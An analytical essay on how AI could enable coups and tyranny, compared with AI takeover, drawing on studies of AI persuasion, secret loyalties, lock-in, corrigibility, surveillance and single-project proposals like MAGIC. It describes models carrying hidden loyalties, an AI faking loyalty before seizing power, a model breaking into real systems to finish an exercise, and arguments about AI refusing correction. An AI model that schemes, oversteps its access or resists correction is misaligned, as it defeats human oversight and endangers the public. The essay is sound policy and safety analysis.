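Some of the abilities in these scenarios already exist. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. A leader who wants to win elections by a landslide before dismantling them could use AI to hold millions of such conversations at once.

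A ruler might prefer to influence people without their noticing, but this seems much harder than persuading them openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's opinion whenever a certain economic policy came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21.

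The two studies suggest that secret manipulation through everyday assistants is less worrying than open argument by an AI that argues well. Open argument is easier to answer, since the other side can use the same AI. However, the eight-week experiment covered only one policy, and its participants could still get their news elsewhere. Neither study shows what would happen in a country where one ruler owned every assistant, newspaper and search engine.

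Buterin observes that governments have learned to let a protest happen and quietly go after the participants later. Police in China did this in late 2022, using phones and facial recognition to trace people who had demonstrated against Covid restrictions. The method works because cameras and phone networks record everybody by default and software can search the records afterwards. A large crowd therefore protects its members less than it once did. Waiting also lets a government avoid sending soldiers to face civilians, which is when soldiers are most likely to refuse orders.

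Frontier models also serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help select targets in operations, Kwon and colleagues write in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. They add that these models increasingly automate the development of their own successors. Davidson and colleagues expect hidden loyalties to become practical under that condition. People still give the orders and can still refuse them, so these uses of AI do not amount to an army without soldiers.

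Presidents Trump and Xi discussed whether that will last when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to the Chinese account, described in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

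There was a shared sentiment but no published text, so there is no definition of "involved" and no way to check compliance. Even a strict version would do little about the danger that worries Buterin, because the dictator in his example is a human who is involved in the decision. Needing many other people to take part used to restrain him, and a rule that asks for one human at the top doesn't require their participation.

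### Does AI help the opposition too?

People other than rulers would have powerful AI too. A dissident could use it to translate, find legal loopholes, secure a phone or expose a forged document, and a small newspaper could search leaked files that once took a whole newsroom to search. Printing presses and the internet helped both governments and their opponents, and many people expect AI to do the same. Buterin's programme depends on this being at least partly true, since he wants as many people as possible to have protective tools.

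Davidson and colleagues accept the point if access really is wide, and they recommend giving the public strategic AI wherever that is safe. But people with the same model can still have unequal power, because most of what an AI can do depends on how many copies run and for how long. A government or a large company can run millions of copies, while a citizen can run only a few. Open-weight models lag the best closed ones in hacking ability by only a short time, but even a lead of a few months could become enormous if AI begins to speed up its own development. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but when the growth rate itself rises, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away.

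The opposition's most effective tactic has usually been to withdraw its cooperation through strikes, mutinies and civil disobedience, which works because the regime needs the people who withdraw. A better AI assistant makes strikers better informed and better organized, but it doesn't make their strike hurt a government that has machines to do the work. The objection therefore fails on this point, at least for a country that has automated its army and most of its economy.

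No country has done so, however, and the dependence will not end everywhere at once. Robots have to be built and maintained, and chips come through supply chains that cross many borders. As long as that is true, citizens and officials can still withhold their cooperation, and AI may make them better at it.

### A tyranny that could not end

Earlier tyrannies ended because the ruler died, his generals turned on him, a foreign army invaded or the money ran out. Opponents could also regroup somewhere remote and wait. Buterin fears that an AI-equipped regime with enough surveillance would leave them nowhere to do this and could stay "locked in" forever.

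Davidson and colleagues consider lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can undo, possible in principle, because a ruler could build AI systems that preserve and pursue his goals far into the future, even after his death. They add a limit that is missing from Buterin's essay. If the coup leaders held only one state, other countries could still prevent lock-in, so permanence requires either world domination or permanent treaties of non-interference. They suggest that one country might achieve domination if it reached superintelligence first. It could then stop others from developing powerful AI, or invent weapons that upset the strategic balance as much as nuclear weapons did. A coup in the United States or China would therefore matter far more than one elsewhere.

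A permanent tyranny is a good deal less likely than tyranny in general, since it requires a successful seizure of power in the right country, a decisive lead over every other country, and AI that stays loyal for generations. The last condition is especially hard to meet because the tyrant would have to solve the alignment problem. Davidson and colleagues note that a plotter might unknowingly use AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and that such a coup could succeed for a time before the AI took power for itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a post about their study, one participant argues that a human coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter has to trust the AI to seize power for him and can't easily use other people to keep it in check when he is trying to get rid of them.

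### Keeping AI from serving a coup

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that would mostly subject AI to the kinds of checks that human soldiers and officials used to provide. Developers would train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant hidden loyalties. To prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup, orders would pass through several officers or require several approvals. Armies would buy from more than one supplier, and those suppliers would use AI from different developers, so that one corrupted model could not compromise every system. More tentatively, they suggest forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, so that human troops would have to deal with any domestic uprising.

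Other measures would make cheating harder. Outside auditors would examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and different human teams would handle different stages of development. A developer could also compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model, store it in several safe places and compare it later. This would reveal whether anybody had altered the model since, but not whether a loyalty had been planted during training. Security would have to hold against the company's own top executives, since they are among the most likely culprits. The study recommends that companies tell many people what their strongest models can do, including legislators from every major party, and share the models themselves with independent bodies where publication would be too dangerous.

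The obvious weakness of these rules is that the people best placed to stage a coup are often the people who would administer them. Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader could remove many of the rules. They answer that some, such as contract terms between a company and a government, can't be changed without the other side's consent, and that many would-be autocrats never plan a coup but would seize power if it were easy. They also hope that powerful people will support the rules now, while none of them knows who will end up in a position to seize power. That hope gets weaker as the front-runners become easier to identify.

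Developers must also decide what the AI should do when the law is unclear, as it would be in the kind of constitutional crisis that a coup tends to produce. They could train it to do whatever the people who wrote its rules intended, but this would give those people hidden power. It could defer to a committee, as people defer to courts, but then the committee could stage the coup. Courts don't have that much power today, since the army would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the legislature and the government too. Or the AI could decide for itself, but an AI that can overrule a general can also overrule the engineers trying to correct it.

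Davidson and colleagues don't choose any of these. Their firmest advice is to spend a great deal of effort looking for strange cases in advance, including absurd ones, and to keep the rules that fail catastrophically least often.

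## Where do the two dangers call for opposite policies?

An AI that always obeys its owner is less likely to escape human control but more useful to a tyrant. Several other safety measures also make a rogue AI less likely while making it easier for a few people to rule everyone else, so anyone who favours them needs some view of which danger is worse.

Writers who compare the two dangers usually call them "AI takeover", in which a misaligned AI seizes power for itself, and "human takeover", in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power.

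### Which danger is worse?

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting events, in May and June 2026. If AI can match the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert saw a 5% chance by 2050, and a 10% chance by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, those chances fall to 1% and 2%.

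The institute also asked how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, at least two of the other eight would be too.

On these numbers, democratic collapse looks several times more likely than mass death, but the forecasts don't measure equivalent things. A collapsed democracy can recover, as Chile did when it became a democracy again in 1990 after becoming a dictatorship in 1973. Under the survey's definition, an AI takeover that killed nobody wouldn't count as a catastrophe. We therefore can't infer from these answers whether permanent tyranny is more likely than permanent loss of control, which is the comparison that matters most here.

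80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, rates AI takeover as the top problem. Concentrated power comes second on the same list, according to Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition*.

Extinction is the one outcome nobody could ever reverse. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant argues that a dictator who killed more than 95% of humanity and left the rest powerless would hardly be different from extinction. Another replies that it would be extremely different, because the survivors might one day change things. For people who hold this second view, extinction is worse than anything else, and slightly reducing its probability could justify accepting a considerable risk of tyranny.

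How good that bargain is depends on how long a tyranny with AI would last. If a regime had a 1% chance of falling in each decade, it would have about an even chance of falling within 700 years, which is short compared with the future that extinction would prevent. But a regime with no foreign rivals, strikes or succession crises might have practically no chance of falling, which would leave survivors little hope of change. Some people also think some fates are worse than extinction. A third participant points out that a ruler with obedient AI could inflict severe suffering on the people he kept alive.

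The two dangers are also hard to prevent for different reasons. Hardly anybody wants to lose control of AI, but the people who might do so by accident lack a reliable way to avoid it. A would-be tyrant wants the outcome that others are trying to prevent, and he may be able to repeal the safeguards.

However, 80,000 Hours notes that most powerful people would lose if a rival seized power, and that some safeguards already look workable. Although it knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, it advises most readers just to bear the risk in mind for now, since clumsy efforts could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power.

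### The case that a human ruler would be worse

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that evolution rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty whenever these were advantageous, and that people still benefit from bad behaviour that nobody sees. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI and watch it constantly during training, and they put great effort into making it kind and honest. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does.

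However, the average AI or human doesn't take over the world. Davidson has to compare an AI that has already seized power with a human who has, and both are probably worse than average.

Davidson distinguishes between two things that developers try to instil in an AI, good values and a readiness to accept correction, often called corrigibility. An AI takeover proves that they failed to instil corrigibility. It is weaker evidence that they failed to instil good values, since an AI might seize power to do something that most people would recognize as good. A human who seizes absolute power is likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and may also be vengeful or sadistic, while an AI with strange goals would have no wish to make anybody suffer. Davidson adds that a human would be more likely to make an enormous mistake, though taking an AI's advice could prevent this.

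Davidson himself raises the most serious difficulty, which is that future models will probably learn mainly from automated tasks with automated scores that reward efficiency and finishing on time. An AI with drives like these might use the future for something of almost no value to humans. A participant in the LessWrong discussion goes further and thinks such training makes unintended goals likely. Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems to complete an exercise, which fits this worry better than Davidson's picture of patient and selfless assistants.

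The participants also disagree about whether a dictator would keep other people alive. One argues that nearly everything humans want, beyond food and shelter, involves other humans, whether their love or their fear. Another answers that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people, so an uncaring dictator might prefer them. This seems possible but speculative. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, while a wide range of AI goals could lead to extinction as a side effect, which is a good reason to think AI takeover would be worse on average.

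Davidson's argument still matters for policy because it undermines the assumption that any human in charge is better than any AI. One participant argues that a policy that makes alignment slightly more likely to succeed changes the outcome only in worlds where people barely succeed or barely fail at it, and that a nearly aligned AI would probably keep some human values. The gap between a human takeover and an AI takeover is smaller in those cases than the gap between, say, a benevolent president and an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips.

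### Why d/acc refuses to trade one for the other

Buterin doesn't rank the dangers. In *d/acc*, he wants tools that protect people without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he borrows a distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons from Scott Alexander's older essays. Violence is symmetric because it works as well for bad people as for good ones, whereas honest debate favours whoever is right. A practical test of an AI safety measure is therefore to ask what it would do if the wrong person controlled it.

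According to *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the 80,000 Hours guide, some people regard human and AI takeover as two forms of a single danger, power concentration. This view suits d/acc, because a world in which many people hold power and can defend themselves is harder for any human or machine to conquer. The dangers can also make each other worse. 80,000 Hours grants that a single dominant developer would have less reason to neglect safety, but adds that the struggle to become that developer could make rivals take more risks.

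Refusing to accept more of one danger to reduce the other works only as long as someone can find policies that reduce both. If no such policy is ready in time, governments and companies will still have to decide whether to publish a model's weights and whether to let a rival catch up.

### What each policy does to each danger

| Policy | Effect on loss of control | Effect on centralized human control |
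|---|---|---|
| Fewer frontier developers | Lowers it: fewer possible careless releases and less pressure to hurry | Raises it: fewer rivals who could stop an abusive leader |
| Open weights | Raises it: nobody can recall a dangerous model | Lowers it: outsiders can run and inspect capable models |
| Guarded weights | Lowers it: thieves can't strip out the safeguards | Raises it, unless the guards also restrain the company's own leaders |
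| Monitoring of users | Lowers it: the monitors may catch reckless builders | Raises it: the monitors hold a record of everybody |
| Obedient models | Lowers it: people can correct them or switch them off | Raises it: a ruler no longer needs people who might refuse |
| Delay | Lowers it: researchers gain time for alignment | Lowers it if lawmakers use the time to build checks and nobody controls the pause alone |
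| Liability | Lowers it: careless releases become expensive | Changes it little: armies and governments are hard to sue |
| Defensive technology | Lowers it: an AI has fewer ways to attack people | Lowers it if many people hold the technology |

Of the measures in the table, only delay and defensive technology help against both dangers, and each comes with a condition. Other measures, such as independent audits, also help against both. 80,000 Hours counts audits as protection against takeover by an AI and takeover by humans, because they make it harder for either to tamper with a model's goals unnoticed.

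Government oversight of companies is a less clear case, because it makes a coup by a chief executive harder but may make one by an official easier. It also tends to leave out the military, the most dangerous customer. Buterin thinks that if a superintelligence causes a disaster, an army will probably be responsible, and he expects governments to exempt their armies and military contractors from any safety law. Such an exemption worsens the dangers of both misalignment and centralized control, because the AI with the most weapons is under the weakest rules and is controlled by the people best placed to stage a coup.

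### Obedient models

If a developer could make an AI perfectly obedient, its operators could stop it when it began to do something harmful, then find the fault and retrain it. Obedience is valuable in this case because the operators don't need to get the AI's values right at the first attempt.

An AI that always obeys the person with authority over it would arrest a parliament if ordered to. To prevent that, the developer could teach the AI to refuse bad orders, but it might then refuse correction too. It is hard to tell from the outside whether an AI is refusing because an order is bad or because the order would interfere with a goal it should never have had. An enemy could also forge evidence of a coup to trick the AI running a country's defences into standing down.

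Progress on alignment can make this conflict worse. 80,000 Hours points out that people who expect an AI to turn on them will hesitate to use it to seize power. A reliable method of making AI obey would remove that deterrent, so alignment research would also benefit people planning to seize power.

An AI that refuses some orders but doesn't resist correction would partly resolve this conflict. It could decline to take part in a massacre but let its operators shut it down or retrain it, like a soldier who puts down his rifle and accepts the court martial. The AI would remain correctable, and a tyrant would have to change it before it would help with a massacre.

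Unlike a soldier, though, an AI that refuses an order may be retrained to obey by the next day. A model's refusal is therefore only as effective as the rules about who may retrain it. If one person can retrain it alone, its refusal might delay him by a week. If he needs the agreement of several people who don't depend on him, the refusal gives them a warning and some time to act. The approvals that Davidson and colleagues want for military orders would work in much the same way.

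Sharing authority over an AI moves most of the conflict from the machine to the people around it. That is probably an improvement, since lawyers and officials have centuries of experience with shared authority. But it slows decisions. An army under attack will want its AI to act at once, and a commander who has to wait for three signatures will ask for an exception.

Davidson's distinction between corrigibility and good values also suggests a form of insurance. If developers train an AI to be kind as well as correctable, and the correctability fails, people may at least end up under a kind AI. But he acknowledges in the Forethought essay that caring about human welfare could itself give an AI a reason to seek power. An AI that cared only about following instructions would have less motive to take over, but it would be more useful to a dictator.

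### Secrecy

Anyone who steals the weights of a frontier model can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the weights secret. They may also want to hide their training methods, which a competitor could use to reproduce the model, and to limit how many employees can see the weights or the methods.

These precautions also help executives who want to misuse the model. Employees who are told only about their own part of the work don't know its overall purpose, so they see no reason to refuse or warn anybody. Outsiders know even less. In an open letter quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, supporters of open weights argue that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police was a mild case of such a failure.

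Publishing a model's weights would solve the inspection problem, but it would create a worse safety problem if the model is dangerous enough. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies have supported open weights, although the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

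But a company could guard its weights closely and still publish what its best models can do, which rules it trains them to follow and how it uses them internally. Knowing that a company has an AI capable of breaking into power stations is of little use to a thief but helps a legislator a good deal. 80,000 Hours recommends roughly this kind of disclosure, along with stronger protection for whistleblowers.

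The separation isn't perfect. A detailed description of a new ability can show rivals that it is possible and hint at how to achieve it. Auditors need access to a model to examine it properly, so each one is another person a spy can bribe. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could cite either problem, honestly or not, which is a reason to let someone else decide what has to stay secret.

Buterin treats secrecy as a mild, often overlooked form of central control, and in *d/acc* he criticizes food and vaccine companies whose closed methods shield them from public scrutiny. For AI he has also suggested splitting model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). If several organizations each held a part and all of them were needed to run the model, a thief would have to steal from every one, and a rogue executive would have to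 persuade the others. Splitting the weights would therefore protect against both outsiders and insiders, which few security measures do. It would not help if the organizations conspired, or if one of them assembled a complete copy while the model was running.

Governments can also gain power by restricting access to AI in the name of safety. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Such an order keeps strong hacking tools away from some hostile users. It also lets one government decide whether foreigners, who cannot vote in its elections, may use the best AI.

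### Watching everyone

If almost anyone could build a catastrophic AI, stopping most of the people who tried would not be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how civilization could survive an invention that let small groups destroy it. One answer he imagined is the "freedom tag", a device that everybody would have to wear. In the passage that Buterin quotes in *d/acc*, Bostrom compares it to the ankle tags that some countries use as an alternative to prison. The freedom tag would continuously upload encrypted video and audio, which machines would interpret in real time.

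Buterin rejects this kind of solution, but one of his forecasts strengthens the case for it. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Inspectors can find a supercomputer because it fills a building and uses as much electricity as a town, but they can't find a dangerous program on a laptop without looking into people's homes. A government that relied only on prevention could begin by inspecting a few hundred data centres and, within several years, feel obliged to watch the whole population.

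Universal monitoring might well stop some reckless builders. But it would watch so many people that even an accurate system would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million, it would flag 8,000 innocent people a day worldwide. Somebody would have to investigate them, and would have power over them while doing so.

The operators could also change what the system looked for. Tags that could recognize a conversation about building a rogue AI could also recognize one about organizing a strike, and the switch would need no new equipment and perhaps no public announcement. A government that inherited the tags would have, on its first day, a better surveillance system than the network of informers that the Stasi took almost three decades to build.

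The system would also have to cover the whole world, or reckless builders would move to places it didn't cover. Worldwide coverage would leave no countries outside a tyrant's reach, and Davidson and colleagues considered such countries the most important protection against lock-in.

Buterin doubts that the people at the centre would be reliable even with good intentions. He suggests that research funded by major governments, which made viruses more dangerous, may have caused the Covid pandemic, and he criticizes the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. Scientists still dispute the origin of Covid, but the WHO's delay is enough to support his argument. When everybody depends on one authority, everybody shares its mistakes, which some people could avoid if other authorities gave better advice.

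A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* proposes a compromise in which people would let each other's AIs scan their computers for signs of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The AIs would report only findings that met an agreed threshold, so people could catch serious threats without giving a state access to their private lives.

Because the scheme is voluntary, it would miss the people it most needs to include, such as someone building a weapon. Making it compulsory would require an authority to punish refusal. If most people used the same scanning software, its developers could also hide a loyalty in it that would reach most of the world's computers. Several independent programs would make this less likely but would lead to more disagreement about what counts as a threat.

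For this reason d/acc puts more effort into making attacks fail than into catching every attacker. It is much less certain that any defence could contain a superintelligence, and people who doubt it will keep proposing some form of monitoring.

### An invented example: one project or five?

Numbers make it easier to see how the two dangers combine. Those in this example are invented, and nobody should read them as estimates.

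Suppose that either one project or five projects build superintelligence. Each project has an independent chance r of releasing a misaligned AI, and a single release is enough for a disaster. There is also a 20% chance that the leader in AI would abuse its power. That abuse leads to tyranny every time if the leader has no rivals, but only one time in five if it has four. The chance of tyranny, t, is therefore 20% × 100% = 20% with one project and 20% × 20% = 4% with five.

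To avoid disaster, all n projects must avoid releasing a misaligned AI and the leader must not become a tyrant. The chance that something goes wrong is:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ × (1 − t)

If r is 5%, one project gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24.0%, and five projects give 1 − 0.95⁵ × 0.96 = 1 − 0.774 × 0.96 = 25.7%.

| Chance that each project releases a misaligned AI | Total risk with one project | Total risk with five projects |
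|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.6% | 13.2% |
| 5% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 28.0% | 43.3% |

Five projects are safer than one when r, each project's chance of releasing a misaligned system, is 2%, and more dangerous when r is 5% or 10%. Having five cuts the chance of tyranny by 16 percentage points whatever r is, but it also raises the chance of at least one misaligned release. That increase is 7.6 points when r is 2% (from 2% to 9.6%) and 31 points when r is 10% (from 10% to 41%). The two arrangements are equally risky when r is about 4.5%.

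This total treats the two disasters as equally bad. Someone who considered tyranny half as bad as AI takeover would prefer a single project once r exceeded about 2.1%. Someone who, like Davidson, considered tyranny twice as bad would prefer five projects until r reached about 10%. If only AI takeover mattered, a single project would be better at any r above zero. Two people could therefore accept every probability in the example and still want opposite policies.

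The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the projects fail independently. Real projects use similar training methods and data, and their staff read the same papers, so one flaw might affect them all. If the five either all failed or all succeeded, the chance of any failure would be the same as for one project. Even with r at 10%, the total risk with five would then be 13.6%, less than half the 28.0% for one. If their failures were equally likely to be shared or independent, the total for five would be 28.5%, almost the same as for one.

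Shared flaws appear to lower the risk here only because the example assumes that releasing one rogue AI is fatal. If well-behaved AIs could contain a rogue one, five projects would be safer than the table suggests, but a shared flaw would remove that advantage by making all five AIs rogue at once.

Competition may also raise r, because five projects racing each other could cut corners that a lone project would not. If r were 2% for a monopolist and 5% for each of five rivals, the monopolist would have the lower total, 21.6% against 25.7%. By contrast, five projects have the lower total in the table when r is 2% for everyone. How much racing raises r therefore matters at least as much as the number of projects.

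Delay reduces the total risk with either one project or five if researchers use the time to lower r. Cutting r from 10% to 5% lowers the total from 28.0% to 24.0% with one project and from 43.3% to 25.7% with five. The benefit is larger with five because each of them becomes safer. People who disagree about how many projects there should be can therefore agree on slowing down. Alexander says in *Against SURA* (2026) that the chances of survival are highest with a worldwide pause. Buterin opposes Alexander's Plan C but also wants the means to slow AI.

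Better alignment can't bring the lone project's risk below 20%, however, because its leader alone poses that much risk. And the benefit of delay depends on whoever enforces it not becoming a new danger. Suppose that a delay cuts r from 5% to 2% for each of five projects. The total risk falls from 25.7% to 13.2% if nobody gains power from the delay. If enforcing it creates an authority that nobody can check, with the same 20% chance of abusing its position, the total is 27.7%, slightly higher than without the delay.

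## Why does d/acc object to building frontier AI in one trusted project?

If every extra developer adds to the chance that someone releases a rogue AI, one remedy is to have a single developer and make it as trustworthy as possible. In 2023 Buterin described this as the default path for people who worry about AI, and he thinks it leads to "a minimal AI world government". Much of d/acc is his attempt to find an alternative.

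### What the proposals involve

He had in mind the plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments that signed its treaty would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a certain size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. These governments would also withhold advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

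MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs whose limits people can know in advance. They would build something stronger only after proving the previous system safe, and would stop if they couldn't. The site would be disconnected from the internet and might stand in a neutral country such as Singapore. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they leaked anything. Member countries would share the benefits, beginning with medical and other scientific discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this.

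In a "pivotal act", whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI would use it for one action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one, with no need for a treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has used the example of destroying the world's advanced AI chips, to illustrate the power required rather than as a plan. Buterin describes the intended result as a world where humans are still in charge but defence is easier. D/acc aims for much the same result, but Buterin objects to one group bringing it about without asking everyone else.

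In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue against proposals for a national project or a coalition of democracies to win the AI race and then set the terms. They quote three examples. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owners a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that the United States had to get it before China. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that gave up competing.

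In January 2026 Forethought released *The International AGI Project Series*, a set of papers on governments developing AGI together. It described the series as work in progress that it did not plan to pursue further. One paper, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English and tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. Alexander's Plan C also depends on a lead, but one held by a few safety-minded companies.

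### Why one project looks safer

A developer with no competitors can spend another six months on testing without losing customers or funding. *Taking control* (2023), which supports MAGIC, argues that a worldwide cap on computing power would let the consortium study how to control AI "without getting locked into a dangerous race to godlike AI". The staff would also have only one set of weights to guard.

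The most persuasive argument for a single project is that when several companies build frontier AI, everyone's safety depends on the least careful one. A monopoly removes that company, provided that governments can enforce it.

The MAGIC paper adds that safe designs will probably be weaker and less profitable at first, so a company that adopted them would lose to one that didn't. Only a developer without rivals would avoid this problem. The paper also argues that a treaty would give poorer countries some say over a technology that a few American companies now control.

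The danger of tyranny is not by itself a sufficient answer to these arguments for a single project. In the invented example above, one project carried less total risk than five once each project's chance of releasing a misaligned AI passed about 4.5%. But most of the benefits of a single project come from banning all the others, and governments could in principle agree to that ban without creating an institution that owns the world's only advanced AI.

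### From a consortium to a government

Buterin thinks a consortium that built superintelligence would have "a natural path" to becoming a minimal world government. Hausenloy and colleagues don't propose a world government, but their plan could lead to one. The treaty would regulate data centres in every member country and control who could buy advanced chips. If the research went well, MAGIC's AI could do a large share of the world's paid work, and someone would have to divide the proceeds among nations. A body with all these powers would affect most people more than their own parliament does.

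Somebody who took control of MAGIC would gain the superintelligence, and every rival project would already be illegal. Nuclear inspection, the usual comparison, doesn't carry the same risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries aren't secretly making bombs but has none of its own, so somebody who took it over would gain only inspectors and records.

The consortium would also have to monitor more and more organizations. In 2023 one researcher estimated that probably about 30 organizations could gather enough chips to train a leading model, which is a manageable number to watch. But as algorithms improve, smaller training runs produce equally capable models. Buterin notes in *d/acc* that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a very strong model for about $6 million, soon after Californian legislators had aimed a safety bill at models costing more than $100 million. Hausenloy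 and colleagues foresee this problem and propose lowering the cap over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the cap would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years, from 10²⁴ operations to 10²¹, and MAGIC would then be watching universities and small businesses.

International bodies hardly ever turn into governments. They are more often too weak, and powerful members ignore them. But a weak MAGIC wouldn't stop a reckless developer whom a powerful government wanted to protect, and Buterin fears a consortium strong enough to overrule both the United States and China.

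Supporters could try to build the checks into the consortium, for instance by requiring American and Chinese officials to approve every major decision. This might work for as long as the two governments distrusted each other. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the locks and background checks in some detail, but not who would appoint or dismiss the director. A neutral host would be little help in a crisis, since Singapore could not defend the building against either country.

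### Whom would people trust with it?

Buterin's main practical objection is that people don't trust anyone to run such a project. In November 2023 he ran polls on three platforms, asking whether AI too dangerous to release to everyone should go to one group ten years before anyone else or be delayed ten years for everybody. On each platform, he ran one poll in which the group was a company, one in which it was a government and one in which it was a multinational body. Most respondents preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

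Buterin admits that each poll was small but thinks the uniformity of the results makes up for it. The results are unlikely to be luck, since nine in a row would happen only about once in 512 tries if people were evenly split. But uniformity can't correct a bias that all nine polls share. The respondents chose to answer, and presumably many of them follow Buterin, who is best known for Ethereum, a system designed so that its users don't have to trust a central operator. Such people would probably reject a monopoly whatever the general public thought.

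The question also made delay look easy, because Buterin did not ask whom people would trust to enforce a ten-year wait. He left out the existing situation, in which several companies were racing and the public had chosen none of them. Someone could distrust every possible monopolist and still prefer a monopoly to that race.

The nine polls are some evidence that a plan for a monopoly would meet resistance from the technically minded people whose cooperation it needs. They don't show whether the public would choose a consortium that builds AI, inspectors who only stop others from building it, or several competing developers under regulation. A useful survey would put those choices to a random sample.

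Based on the results, Buterin wondered whether governments might find more support for banning extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, while requiring developers to open-source whatever remained legal. Like MAGIC, this would stop reckless developers, but nobody would own the forbidden technology. It would also give up the consortium's safety research, and open-sourcing the legal models is a good idea only if the ban's threshold is low enough to cover the dangerous ones.

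### When the centre makes the mistake

Buterin objects in both of his long essays that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His examples come mostly from Covid, including compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates, which he blames for a political backlash that may last for decades. Similarly, if an AI consortium shut down harmless research because of a false alarm, people might ignore a later alarm that was real.

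The pandemic is evidence for both sides. Governments paid for vaccines on a scale no private group could have managed, and the first ones reached the public within a year. Buterin would answer that governments could have funded the work without controlling it or keeping the methods closed.

Buterin's other example is OpenAI. A nonprofit board controlled the company so that people without a financial stake could stop it from doing something dangerous. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave almost no explanation. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Buterin called the arrangement a well-intentioned attempt at a check that ended up giving power to a few unaccountable people acting on secret information.

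Someone who favours a single project could draw the opposite lesson, that the board was too weak to be much of a safeguard. It had the legal authority to remove the man in charge but lost within a week, because the company's angry employees could take their skills to a rich competitor.

Both readings have some merit. MAGIC's scientists would sign agreements not to work on similar AI after leaving, and the moratorium would make such work illegal almost everywhere, so they couldn't threaten to continue it elsewhere, as OpenAI's employees did. This would make it much easier for a careful board to order a halt, but also for a bad director to ignore everyone who worked for him. The treaty's drafters wouldn't know in advance which kind of leadership the project would have.

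### What rivals would do

MAGIC would at least be open to every country. A national project or a pivotal act would be one side's attempt to dominate, and Katzke and Futerman argue that other countries would try to stop it.

They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions that make people want to race, namely that superintelligence would give whoever has it first a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A nuclear power is safe today because it could retaliate after an attack. If an American superintelligence might be able to disable Chinese or Russian missiles, either country would have reason to sabotage American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might hope that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would not bring nuclear retaliation.

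The rival could also steal the weights, which would end the American lead. Good security doesn't remove the problem, because a rival whose spying fails has more reason to attack.

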